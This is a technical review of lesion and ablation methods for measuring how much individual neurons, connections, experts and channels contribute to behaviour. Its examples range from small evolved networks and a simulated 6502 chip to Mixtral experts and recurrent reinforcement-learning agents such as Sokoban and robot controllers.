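Aharonov-Barki and colleagues built a ten-neuron recurrent network that contains redundancy, feedback and neurons that change how another neuron responds. Six neurons are active by default. Neuron 8 responds to its input only when neurons 2 and 3 are both on. The network's performance is the activity of neuron 10, which also sends feedback to the rest of the network.

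The team first measured importance by the correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's performance. By this measure, neuron 9 looked important, although it has no influence on performance. Turning off neurons one at a time avoided this mistake but failed to detect the importance of neurons 4 to 6, which are redundant. A method based on lesioning several neurons at once detected every neuron that matters, including the small effect of neuron 10's feedback. To measure that effect, the team cut neuron 10's signal to the other neurons but kept recording its activity, because silencing it completely would have removed the performance measure.

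### Fitting contributions to combined lesions

The successful method looks for one number per neuron that predicts the effect of any combination of lesions. Let $m_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it is off, and let $P_m$ be the performance of that network divided by the intact network's performance. The method chooses contributions $c_i$ and a curve $f$ that minimise the average squared error

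$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_m \left[f\left(\sum_i m_i c_i\right) - P_m\right]^2.$$

The absolute values of the contributions must add up to 1, and $f$ may never decrease.

The method uses a sample of the $2^N$ combinations. It starts from random contributions and alternates between two steps. It first holds the contributions fixed, finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the measured performances, and smooths it. It then holds the curve fixed, adjusts the contributions to reduce the error, and rescales them. For the ten-neuron network, 64 of the 1,024 combinations were enough, and the fit converged after ten rounds. The sample contained only light lesions, in which each neuron had at most a 20% chance of being turned off, and heavy lesions, in which that chance was above 90%. On a test set of 230 combinations of every severity, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was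 0.9978.

The curve $f$ lets the method handle neurons that depend on each other. For two units $a$ and $b$ in a network that scores either 1 or 0, the values below reproduce the score of every combination.

| Case | Contributions of $a$ and $b$ | $f$ is 1 if the intact contributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 1/2, 1/2 | at least 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| $a$ restrains $b$ | 1/2, −1/2 | at least 0 |

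These contributions equal the units' Shapley values, and the shape of $f$ also distinguishes redundancy from synergy, which Shapley values alone don't do.

However, other contributions can fit equally well. If either unit suffices, contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 also reproduce every score, as long as $f$ rises to 1 between 0 and 0.1. The method could therefore give one of two interchangeable neurons nearly all the credit, depending on where the fitting starts. Scores that fall gradually with damage constrain the contributions more than all-or-nothing scores do. The Shapley value avoids the problem because a given set of scores determines exactly one value for each unit. Keinan and colleagues, who included two of the original authors, adopted it to overcome shortcomings of earlier methods.

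### The contribution matrix and its two indices

Running the method separately for each task gives the contribution matrix, in which $C_{ik}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to task $k$. Its rows are neurons and its columns are tasks, the reverse of the turn-off matrix.

The normalisation also differs. The turn-off matrix divides each unit's effects by their total over the tasks, which hides how much the unit matters overall. The contribution matrix divides by a total over the neurons, separately for each task, so a neuron that matters little to every task has small entries throughout. Negative contributions keep their sign.

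Aharonov-Barki and colleagues define the localisation of task $k$ as

$$L_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}(C_{*k})}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}},$$

where $C_{*k}$ is the task's column. The denominator is the largest possible standard deviation, which occurs when a single neuron makes the whole contribution. The index is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. If $q$ of the $N$ neurons share the work equally and the others do nothing, it equals

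$$\sqrt{\frac{N-q}{q(N-1)}}.$$

In a ten-neuron network, that is 0.67 for two neurons and 0.33 for five.

The specialisation index applies the same idea to a neuron's row. It measures how unequal the neuron's contributions to different tasks are, so it is more similar to the task-specificity score than the localisation index is. But the paper reports only localisation values and gives no example of a neuron that the specialisation index correctly identified as specialised.

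### Evolved agents that look for food

The same paper analysed evolved networks that control simulated agents searching for food. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment. An agent has 150 time steps on a 30-by-30 grid, with poison all over the grid and food only in a zone in one corner. The agent can see that a nearby cell contains something, but can tell food from poison only in the cell it occupies. Its score is the amount of food it eats minus the amount of poison. Evolution starts with 100 random networks and runs for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Each new generation comes from recombining and mutating networks that scored well.

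These agents repeatedly evolved a command neuron, which switches the agent from exploring to feeding once it has eaten some food. Researchers found this neuron by ablating one neuron at a time. Single ablation can therefore work well when one neuron controls a behaviour and no other neuron can take over.

The fitted contributions agreed with what the researchers already knew about three of the networks. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three. One agent had a sensor for its position and didn't need feedback from its motor neurons, so their contributions were near zero. The other two agents used that feedback as part of their memory, and their motor neurons contributed substantially.

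| Agent | Neurons | Correlation of predicted and actual performance | Localisation | Number of equal contributors with the same localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.56 | 2.6 |
| Motor feedback, smaller network | 10 | 0.9922 | 0.35 | 4.8 |
| Motor feedback, larger network | about 20 | 0.9967 | 0.47 | about 4 |

The last column follows from the formula for equal contributors. It is easier to interpret than the index, because the same index value corresponds to different numbers of neurons depending on the network's size.

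Each correlation comes from 100 test lesions that ranged from no damage to the loss of every neuron. This range makes high correlations easier to achieve, since the number of silenced neurons alone would probably predict part of the variation. The paper gives no such baseline. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) provide a better comparison. Their revised method predicted the effects of combined lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did. They also applied it to the connections between neurons and identified the ones that form the core of a controller.

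Even so, one number per neuron isn't always enough. Ruppin reports that more complex controllers needed extra contributions for certain groups of neurons. To see why, suppose a controller works if neurons $p$ and $q$ are both on, or if $r$ and $s$ are both on, but not if only $p$ and $r$ or only $q$ and $s$ are on. Because $f$ never decreases, the contributions of each working pair must add up to more than those of each failing pair. But the two working pairs contain the same four neurons as the two failing pairs, so their combined totals must be equal. No set of single-neuron contributions can satisfy both conditions.

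### Lesioning every transistor of a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely. It used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor almost identical to the one in the Atari console. Other researchers had reconstructed the 6502's wiring from microscope images. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and could start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

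Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The last column of the table shows the task-specificity score that the turn-off analysis would give such a transistor if a failed start counts as a 100% loss.

| Games that fail to start | Transistors | Share of the chip | Task-specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% | 0 |
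| Two | 200 | 6% | 0.06 |
| One | 186 | 5% | 0.22 |
| None | 1,565 | 45% | undefined |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game would have the highest possible score. Jonas and Kording call the idea that these transistors are specific to a game "grossly misleading", because they form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. One game might need a particular circuit before its first frame while the other two do not. Other transistors could then look specialised if the test used different games or a later frame. Chance can't explain the pattern, because the simulation gives the same result every time.

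The 1,560 transistors with a score of 0 would all look task-agnostic, but they don't necessarily compute something that Donkey Kong and Pitfall have in common as games. Many are probably necessary for running any program at all. Similarly, a recurrent policy might need a unit in every game because the unit keeps the other units' activity in a workable range, not because it detects a feature that many games share.

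According to the methods section, each lesion forced a transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently on, although the paper describes the transistors as removed. A transistor stuck on can disrupt a circuit that would have worked without it, so the counts don't show how many transistors the chip needs. The test also ended at the first frame, because the simulator was slow and had no working controls. A lesion that would have ruined the game a minute later therefore counted as harmless.

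The comparison with trained networks is also limited. The processor reads each game's program from memory and runs all programs on the same circuits, so none of its transistors could store anything about Donkey Kong. A trained policy has no separate program. Its weights contain everything it has learned about each game, so some of its units could specialise. The chip therefore shows that a part can matter to only one task without being specialised for it, but we can't estimate from it how often this happens in a trained policy.

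Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be to score ablations both on complete games and on short situations that require one skill, such as dodging a single shot.

### A Space Invaders network with one harmful input

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a network that plays a game, which is closer to a recurrent policy. An evolutionary algorithm chose both its wiring and its weights, and the settings favoured removing connections over adding them. A separate network compressed each screen into six numbers, and the evolved network received the numbers for two successive screens. The evolved network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons were inputs and six were outputs, one for each action, which leaves one hidden neuron.

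The researchers ran evolution 32 times and kept the network with the best score, 1,300 points, but it averaged only 337 over many games. Random play averaged 148 and a human player 1,652, so the network's gain over random play was about 13% of the human's. The network did have real skill, since it scored only 175 when it received random noise instead of the game and 129 when the researchers shuffled its weights.

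Turning off one neuron at a time showed that input neurons −1 and −9 mattered most. (Input neurons have negative labels.) Turning off neuron 4 or −5 improved the score, and turning off neuron 0 made little difference. But when connections were removed one at a time, removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. This looks contradictory, because turning off neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with ten others.

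Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", so the agent does nothing when this output is stronger than the others. Input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, while neuron 0's inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without the self-connection, the input from −4 drives neuron 0 so strongly that the agent often freezes and loses points. If that input is also missing, there is no excitation from −4 to suppress.

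| Connection from 0 to itself | Connection from −4 to 0 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Intact | Removed | Plays normally |
| Removed | Intact | Often freezes |
| Removed | Removed | Plays normally |

Turning off neuron 0 removes both connections at once, as in the last row, so it causes no harm. Someone who knew only the single-neuron results would overlook neuron 0, and someone who knew only the single-connection results might conclude that the self-connection helps the agent aim or dodge.

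Shapley values were estimated from 1,000 random orders. Among the connections, the self-connection had the highest value, and the input from neuron −4 had a large negative value, as expected when one part restrains another. Among the neurons, neuron 0 ranked first and neuron −4 had a negative value.

The mechanism explains the ranking of the connections better than the ranking of the neurons. Turning off neuron 0 always removes both its self-connection and the harmful input, so it can't make the agent freeze that way. The neuron's high value must come from networks in which other neurons are off as well. This may be because the researchers turned off neurons by cutting their connections. An output neuron with no connections may still produce a constant output, which depends on its bias, a fixed number added to its input. The agent could then choose "no action" whenever damage elsewhere weakens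 the other outputs, whereas an intact neuron 0 would inhibit itself and let the agent choose another action. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's importance to its self-connection, but they don't test this explanation against others.

They also estimated the average interaction for all pairs of connections. The self-connection and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction. Several other pairs showed paradoxical effects. The number of such pairs is uncertain, because the researchers used only 100 random orders for this analysis and chose the cut-off for a strong interaction arbitrarily.

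Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlations had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The agreement with the score could be mistaken for independent support for the misleading single-lesion ranking. Both measurements came from the same single lesions, so they missed any effects that appear only when several parts are off.

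### Why activity is a poor guide to importance

Neuron 9 in the hand-built network was active at the right times but did nothing useful. Jonas and Kording found similarly misleading activity in the chip. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of the five they examined in detail was directly involved in setting that brightness.

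A nearly silent unit can matter a great deal, so the opposite error is also possible. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, using a recurrent network of 36 units that generates a chaotic series of numbers. Training changed only the output layer and left the recurrent weights at their random starting values. The researchers calculated Shapley values for the output itself, separately at every time step, so each unit's contribution is a series of numbers. The contributions of all the units add up to the network's output.

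The first test of the method used 30 sine waves, where the right answer is easier to see. When the output was the sum of the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave, and when the output was twice the sum, each contribution was twice as large. When the sum passed through $\tanh$, which squeezes large values towards 1 or −1, each contribution had a different shape from its wave. The effect of $\tanh$ on one wave depends on the values of all the others at that moment, so knowing one wave isn't enough to work out its contribution.

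In the trained network, the activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large. A large output weight can produce this effect: a hypothetical weight of 100 would turn an activity of 0.007 into a change of 0.7 in the output. The unit with the largest output weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. The pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

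The firing analysis in the Atari study would have missed unit 32, because its threshold of 0.3 is more than 40 times the highest value unit 32 reached.

Weights explain only part of the difference between a unit's activity and its contribution. The correlation between the two was positive for some units, negative for others and about zero for the rest. This network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activities, so if removing a unit only subtracted its term from that sum, its contribution would be a scaled copy of its activity, and the two would be perfectly correlated. One reason they aren't is that removing a unit also changes the activity of all the units it influences.

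Another reason may be that Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output layer after each lesion so that the damaged network could still function. The contributions they calculated therefore measure what the network loses after partly adapting, whereas ordinary ablation leaves the weights unchanged. They also report a version without retraining in a supplement. A second network, which had 100 units and produced waves of different frequencies, showed a similar mismatch between activity and contribution.

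A large contribution to the output, like a large shift in action probabilities, doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to the score. Fakhar and colleagues regard the two kinds of contribution as complementary, and an experimenter could report both for the same policy.

### Concentrated and distributed work in larger networks

Dixit and colleagues applied the Shapley approach to larger networks and found that the training method affects how many of its neurons a network depends on. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, ten with each of three methods, two of which penalised large weights. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the networks trained with a penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without one. Removing the other 160 neurons did not reduce accuracy in the penalised networks and reduced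 it slightly in the others.

To compare networks, they used an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly shares are distributed. With $c_i$ for a neuron's Shapley value,

$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}, \qquad D = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}.$$

$D$ is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes, so its scale is the reverse of the localisation index's. If 40 of 200 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, $D$ would be 0.70. Squaring removes the signs, so a harmful neuron counts as much as a helpful one with an effect of the same size. $D$ was lower in larger networks, and the penalties reduced it further.

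One type of penalty also produced a few hub neurons that helped recognise many digits, while most neurons contributed very little. Without a penalty, some neurons helped the network recognise certain digits but hindered its recognition of others. Hub neurons could look task-agnostic in a turn-off map. The finding matters for the Atari study because it suggests that a penalty on the weights can encourage shared units without changing how often the network practises each task.

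In networks of up to 50 neurons trained without a penalty, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its importance, as measured by its Shapley value. The correlation was high in networks trained with the penalty. A method of estimating importance that works in one network can therefore fail in another that does the same task with the same number of neurons.

The team's analysis of Mixtral 8x7B produced something close to a contribution matrix for a large model, with 256 experts and nine tasks, including arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The pattern of contributions was similar for all the tasks in the first six layers, but only for tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction, in later layers. Pooling all the layers could hide this difference.

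One expert in an early layer was unusually important. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from the intact model's 87.8%. Removing the seven other experts in the same layer caused no significant drop. The researchers then tested whether the contributions to simple arithmetic predicted performance on a separate set of math word problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy in word problems |
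|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight improvement |
| The five lowest-ranked | 4% lower on average |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | 14% lower |
| One highly ranked expert | About as much lower as with the 70 lowest-ranked removed |
| The 40 highest-ranked | Falls to zero |

The ranking was therefore useful on problems that weren't used to create it. However, an expert is a subnetwork of many neurons, so this result doesn't show that single neurons in the model are equally easy to rank.

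The same paper also shows that a lesioned network can produce a good result in a different way. It calculates how much each of 1,987 filters in a face-generating network contributed to every pixel. When a group of filters that contributed to teeth was removed, the network generated convincing faces that smiled with closed lips. A score for how realistic the faces looked might have changed very little, although the network had lost the ability to draw teeth. Similarly, an agent that loses one tactic might earn nearly as many points with another, so its score alone would not reveal the loss.

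### From tiny networks to trained policies

The hand-built network and the Space Invaders network show that single ablation can fail, but they can't show how often it fails in other networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag analysed one evolved network in detail and left open how many wiring patterns could produce paradoxical effects in larger networks.

Even in this small network, the researchers sampled combinations of lesions instead of testing them all. Its 19 neurons can be lesioned in 524,288 combinations, and its 51 connections in more than two quadrillion. They tested about 70,000 combinations in all, playing 16 games with each. For larger networks, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same sampling shortcuts as Ghorbani and Zou.

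Size also matters because a larger layer has more room for units that can replace each other, so single ablations might miss more there than in a tiny network. One neuron is about 5% of a 19-neuron network but only 0.4% of a 256-unit LSTM layer. The results from Mixtral and the digit networks are consistent with this, since removing many low-ranked parts did little damage in either case. But size isn't the only factor, because digit networks of equal size distributed computation differently depending on how they were trained.

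Almost none of the neurons in that network resemble a hidden LSTM unit, which receives signals that earlier layers have already processed and can influence every action. Neuron 0 corresponds directly to an action, and the two neurons that mattered most in single ablations supply information from the screen. Turning off an input neuron mainly shows that the agent needs that part of its input.

Evolution may also produce different wiring than the gradient-based training used for the Atari agents. The evolved Space Invaders network kept a harmful input and a second connection that cancelled it, although removing the input would have been simpler. Gradient-based training can weaken a harmful connection a little at each step, so it might leave fewer such pairs. It could still produce them if the harmful signal were useful in other situations, and a policy trained on several games encounters many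 situations where it might be.

Researchers could get some of the certainty of a small system in a large policy by adding a known redundancy to it. They would copy one LSTM unit, giving the copy the same incoming weights and starting state, and halve the outgoing weights of both. The two units would always have the same output and together send the same signals as the original, so the policy would play as before. Turning off one would remove half of the original signal, and turning off both would remove all of it. If half the signal is enough for normal play, the two units are fully redundant, and turning off one unit at a time will miss both. Repeating this with several units that the policy is known to need would show how many of the added pairs a given ablation method can find.

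## Ablation experiments on trained reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who study trained agents have mostly turned off groups of units, image filters or whole modules. Unlike the Atari study, none of the experiments below turned off recurrent units one at a time across several tasks. Nobody knows in advance how a trained agent works, so the results can't be checked against known answers, which is what made the small systems useful. In most of the experiments from 2018 to 2020, researchers looked for damage and then explained it. In some newer ones, they predicted which parts should matter before turning anything off.

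### Early experiments, 2018 to 2020

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen studied a robot that learned to guide a metal loop along a curved wire. Its network had no recurrent layer. They trained the network from scratch five times, split one layer of each trained network into ten groups of neurons and turned off each group in turn. For each of the 50 ablations, they recorded 48 numbers instead of a score: the changes in the robot's sideways and turning movements for each of 24 images.

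A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 ablations into six types. Every type included groups from at least four of the five networks, and half included all five. Lillian's team concluded that regions with the same functions form each time the network learns the task. But random sorting would produce almost the same result. If each of a network's ten groups fell into one of six equally likely types at random, a given type would have a $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16%, chance of containing none of them. The average type would then include 4.2 of the five networks, compared with the observed 4.5.

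In a later study, *How Do You Act?*, two of the three researchers and Moritz Schneider measured scores. They trained one agent, again without a recurrent layer, for each of three control tasks. Each network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. They zeroed a block of neighbouring units, ran the agent, moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. They rescaled the returns so that the intact agent scored 1 and the minimum return was 0. The table shows the results for blocks covering 30% of a layer (120 units in the first layer).

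| Task | Block in the first layer | Block in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole up on a moving cart and balance it | Most blocks harmful | Nearly all very harmful |
| Swing up a pendulum (no cart) | Most blocks harmful | Few harmful |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | No effect | Nearly all very harmful |

The balancing agent generally kept its full score even with half of its first layer turned off. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen suggest that the first layer encodes how to swing up a pole and the second encodes how to control a cart.

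The table shows that three networks, each trained on a different task, had different weak points. With a single agent per task, the differences could even come from the starting weights. The pendulum and balancing rows resemble a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Neuroscientists value this pattern because it rules out the possibility that one task is simply more sensitive to any damage. The argument requires both tasks to run on the same network, so these rows don't show that one network stores two skills in two places.

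The results within each row are also less independent than they look, because consecutive blocks of 120 units share 110 of them. In the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, the researchers also turned off blocks of 20 units in the first layer. The return stayed close to normal for almost all of these blocks, but the agent failed without units 100 to 119 or without units 270 to 289. Of the 29 positions a block of 120 can take in the 400-unit layer, 22 include all of one of these two groups. These 40 units could therefore explain why turning off most of the large blocks did damage, even if the other 360 hardly mattered.

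Some ablations raised the return, which Meyes and colleagues attribute to units that compete with each other. They describe recording one episode per ablation and mention no repeats, so some of the gains may be due to chance. The recordings are more informative about how agents fail. Two ablations each halved the return, but the agent failed differently. After one, it swung the pole up, dropped it and tried again. After the other, the pole spun at high speed until the episode ended.

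In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues turned off single units in agents that had an LSTM, but the units were in the image layers. Each unit was a convolutional channel, which applies one learned filter across the whole image. The agents controlled two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, and had to reach a target. Some had trained with domain randomisation, which uses random colours and textures to prepare a robot for the varied appearance of the real world.

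The researchers zeroed each channel in turn and reported the success rate, the share of targets the arm reached within 20 time steps. Every test used the same grid of targets (80 for Fetch, 125 for Jaco), and the agent always took its most probable action. These choices remove much of the chance variation that affects Atari scores.

Turning off a channel barely affected the Fetch agents and had varied effects on the Jaco agents, whose task was harder. The first image layer had a few very important channels, while channels in the second layer were more similar in importance. One first-layer channel looked useless because the image that should have activated it most strongly was almost black. Turning that channel off lowered a Jaco agent's success rate from 81% to 72%, a drop of about 11 targets.

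Dai's team had expected that training with random colours and textures would make the agents more redundant, so that losing any one channel would matter less, but the results didn't support this. In a test with noisy images, agents trained this way had higher success rates before ablation, but their scores did not vary less from one ablation to the next. Ablations sometimes improved performance, but only under conditions the agent hadn't trained for. A channel that helps in the training environment can reduce performance in another, so its importance depends on the test environment as well as on the network.

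In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues ablated recurrent units in a network that controlled a simulated rat with 38 controllable joints. They trained the rat to run over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a bowl and tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. As in the Atari study, one network learned all four tasks without a label identifying the current task. Sensory input went to a core LSTM, which learned to predict future reward, and then to one or more policy LSTMs, which chose the movements.

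The ablations covered only the tapping task, in two trained agents. One reliably reared up to reach the ball and the other did a spinning jump. The researchers ranked units by how much their activity changed during these movements, then held groups of them at their mean values. The agent could no longer do the spinning jump when 64 units of the last policy layer were held constant. It still jumped when core units were held constant, but sometimes missed the ball. Tapping accuracy also fell less after core ablations than after policy ablations of several sizes.

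Merel and colleagues conclude that the core represents the situation and the policy layers produce the movement. A second experiment supports this: overwriting policy units with activity recorded during a spin sometimes made the agent spin, while overwriting core units in the same way rarely did. The wiring may explain part of this difference, however. The policy layers also receive sensory information through connections that bypass the core, so the agent can still move without a normal core signal. The ablation experiment also lacked a comparison with random groups of 64 units. Because 64 units are half of the 128-unit layer, turning off any 64 might have ended the jump.

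The rat's policy layers had similar activity in different tasks when it made similar movements, while activity in the core differed between tasks. Turning off the same 64 policy units in the other three tasks would have shown whether those tasks also depended on them. This would have resembled the Atari analysis, but with groups of units that the researchers had a reason to choose.

### Testing a mechanism in a Sokoban agent

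*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained a Sokoban agent by reinforcement learning and found that extra computation before the first move helped it solve hard puzzles, which suggested that the agent was planning. In a later study, Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that certain channels of the recurrent state hold the plan by marking the squares where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. They tested this claim by ablating their Sokoban agent.

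The researchers inspected and labelled all 96 channels before the ablation. They classed 59 as path channels: 20 for box movement, ten for agent movement and 29 that combined several directions. Of the other 37, eight showed the positions of objects, eight showed the next action and 21 had no clear pattern. If the labels were right, erasing the memory of the path channels should do far more damage than erasing the memory of the rest. It did, as reported earlier, even when both groups had 37 channels. If the damage had been equal, that would have meant the path channels predicted the agent's moves without storing the plan it used.

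A second experiment altered the channels' values to change the agent's next action. This succeeded in 88.1% of cases for the box and agent channels together, and in 99.7% for four channels that pass the next action to the output layers. Those four are among the 37 channels whose memory the agent could mostly do without. They control the current action but need to store little between steps, because the network can recompute the next action each time. Erasing memory alone would therefore have made them seem unimportant.

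A third test removed connections between channels. When two routes for a box are equally good, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only one route stays active. The researchers predicted that this choice depends on the connections between these channels. In a puzzle with two such routes, they set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Measuring the agent's score could hardly have tested the prediction, because either route would have solved the puzzle.

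Taufeeque's team found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other trained networks, but the ablation results come from one network. Erasing the memory of that network's other 37 channels also did some damage, so the path channels don't hold everything the agent needs to remember.

Other studies of recurrent agents have tested predictions about combinations of units. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li and colleagues looked for the combinations that correlated most strongly with behaviour. Their agents typically took about 250 steps to settle into an efficient loop, but only 50 if they started with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled. This advantage remained when the researchers kept only the most correlated combinations and randomised everything else. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended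 Environments* (2025) describes a similar experiment that also tests a hidden state of all zeros. Both studies measured how quickly the agent settled, so their results can't be converted into game points.

### Partial lesions in a two-arm robot

An October 2026 study of a simulated two-arm robot shows how the effect of a lesion can be mistaken for evidence of specialisation. Li and colleagues gave the robot two recurrent controllers of 64 units each and connected both controllers to both arms. Each controller's signal to the opposite arm was four times as strong as its signal to the arm on its own side. One hand followed a moving target while the other held still against a push. The controllers learned from their position errors instead of from rewards, so this was not strictly reinforcement learning, but the lesion method would work equally well on a recurrent policy.

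The researchers lesioned a whole controller by multiplying all its outgoing signals by a number between 0 and 1, without changing its internal state. Multiplying by 0 removed the controller's influence and brought success in both tasks close to zero. The robot needed both controllers, so this result couldn't distinguish them. Weakening the signals by only 5% was more informative. The table gives the changes in success rate, in percentage points, for two of the four training methods.

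| Training | Weakened controller | Tracking | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task per controller, fixed hands | Left | −19.9 | −7.4 |
| One task per controller, fixed hands | Right | −10.8 | −19.9 |
| Both tasks for both controllers, hands varied | Left | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| Both tasks for both controllers, hands varied | Right | −0.7 | −9.1 |

In both cases, weakening the left controller mainly harms tracking and weakening the right one mainly harms holding. This is a double dissociation within a single network, which the control-task study lacked. It appears even when both controllers learned both tasks with both hands, because the left controller is wired mainly to drive the right hand, which always did the tracking during the test. Weakening the left controller would therefore harm whatever task the right hand had, so Li and colleagues declined to treat the size of a lesion's effect as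 an independent measure of specialisation.

Their separate measure compared how strongly each unit's activity responded to the speed of the target and to the force of the push. By this measure, the controllers with one task each matched their intended roles best, scoring 0.081 against 0.035 for those that learned both tasks. Normalising the lesion effects as in the turn-off matrix would reverse the order, making the controllers that learned both tasks look more specialised, because holding accounts for 65% of the right controller's total effect in the first pair and 93% in the second.

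Large drops in performance can also come from general fragility. In a third training method, each controller had its own task but the hands varied, and the activity measure showed almost no alignment with the intended roles. Yet weakening either controller by 2.5% cut tracking success by 23 to 26 points, compared with 3 to 6 points for the controllers with fixed hands.

Repeating the lesions with the hands' jobs swapped would help separate the two explanations. If the left controller is a tracking specialist, weakening it should still harm tracking when the left hand does the tracking. If only the wiring matters, weakening it should harm holding instead. This test would work on the controllers that learned with varied hands, since the pair in the lower half of the table succeeded in about 40% of trials with either arrangement. It would not work on the controllers that learned with fixed hands,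 because their success rate fell from 81% to below 1% when the jobs were swapped, leaving almost nothing for a lesion to reduce.

### Subnetworks and skill neurons

In their April 2026 study, described earlier, Liu and colleagues used a learned mask to switch off as many weights as each navigation task could do without. They were looking for the parts of an agent that are enough for a task, whereas ablation normally tests which parts are necessary. They describe no recurrent layer in the network.

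The masks removed about 13% of the weights in the grid world and 33% in the underwater simulator. Only about 1.5% of the remaining weights served a single task. In the underwater network, around 85% of these task-specific weights connected the label for the current task to the first hidden layer. The network therefore seems to rely mostly on shared weights and use a few others to identify which object it should look for. An Atari agent with no task label can't divide its weights this way.

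The agent may not need every weight that the mask keeps, because a weight that the mask removed might be able to do the same job. The amount of sharing also depends on how strongly training penalises each weight left on. With a weak penalty, weights that hardly matter could survive in every mask and count as shared. Liu's team argue that training would have removed redundant weights, but repeating the search with stronger penalties would test this directly. They scaled returns between the minimum and maximum achievable in each environment, so their upper reference is the maximum achievable return, unlike a scale on which the intact agent scores 1.

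Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified what they call RL skill neurons without turning anything off. They wanted to stop agents from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. Let $a_{j,t}$ be the activity of neuron $j$ at step $t$, and let $q_t$ measure how well the agent is doing, for example 1 if it has completed the task and 0 if not. The method counts how often the two are on the same side of their averages:

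$$\mathrm{Acc}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[(a_{j,t} > \bar a_j) = (q_t > \bar q)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Score}_j = \max(\mathrm{Acc}_j,\ 1-\mathrm{Acc}_j).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when both comparisons have the same answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 steps, and a neuron has above-average activity in 700 of those and in 50 of the other 200. Activity and success match in $700 + 150 = 850$ steps, so the score is 0.85. The second formula gives an equally high score to a neuron whose activity is reliably below average during success.

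A high score doesn't show that a neuron causes success. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, the activity of a neuron that responds to an open drawer would match success almost perfectly, even if it had no effect on the arm's actions. Lan and colleagues tested their selection by slowing learning in the top-ranked neurons while the agent trained on further tasks, and comparing this with slowing learning in randomly chosen neurons. In the three pairs of robot tasks they tested, the average success rate was 0.90 to 0.96 with their selection and 0.72 to 0.78 with random neurons. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which neurons to protect during training.

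Protecting a neuron and turning it off test different kinds of importance, because a neuron can matter a great deal for what an agent learns next without affecting how it performs now. The agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Protecting only the critic's neurons worked better on average than protecting only the actor's. But a trained agent of this kind doesn't use its critic when it plays, so turning off any of the critic's neurons would leave the score unchanged.

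### Screening every unit or testing a hypothesis

Screening means turning off every unit, or every block of units, and looking for large effects. It requires no theory of how the agent works, so it can find parts nobody suspected were important, such as the almost black filter in the Jaco agent. However, researchers explain the effects after seeing them, and they can usually find an explanation that fits. For example, the idea that one layer handles swinging and another handles carts came from the same results it explains.

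To test a hypothesis, researchers start with a claim about what certain units do, then predict what will and won't change when those units are turned off. They also need a comparison group with the same number of units. The Sokoban and skill-neuron studies had one, but the virtual rat study did not. The main weakness is that the test covers only the units and behaviours the researchers thought of. A correct prediction can also fit a rival explanation, as the two-arm robot shows.

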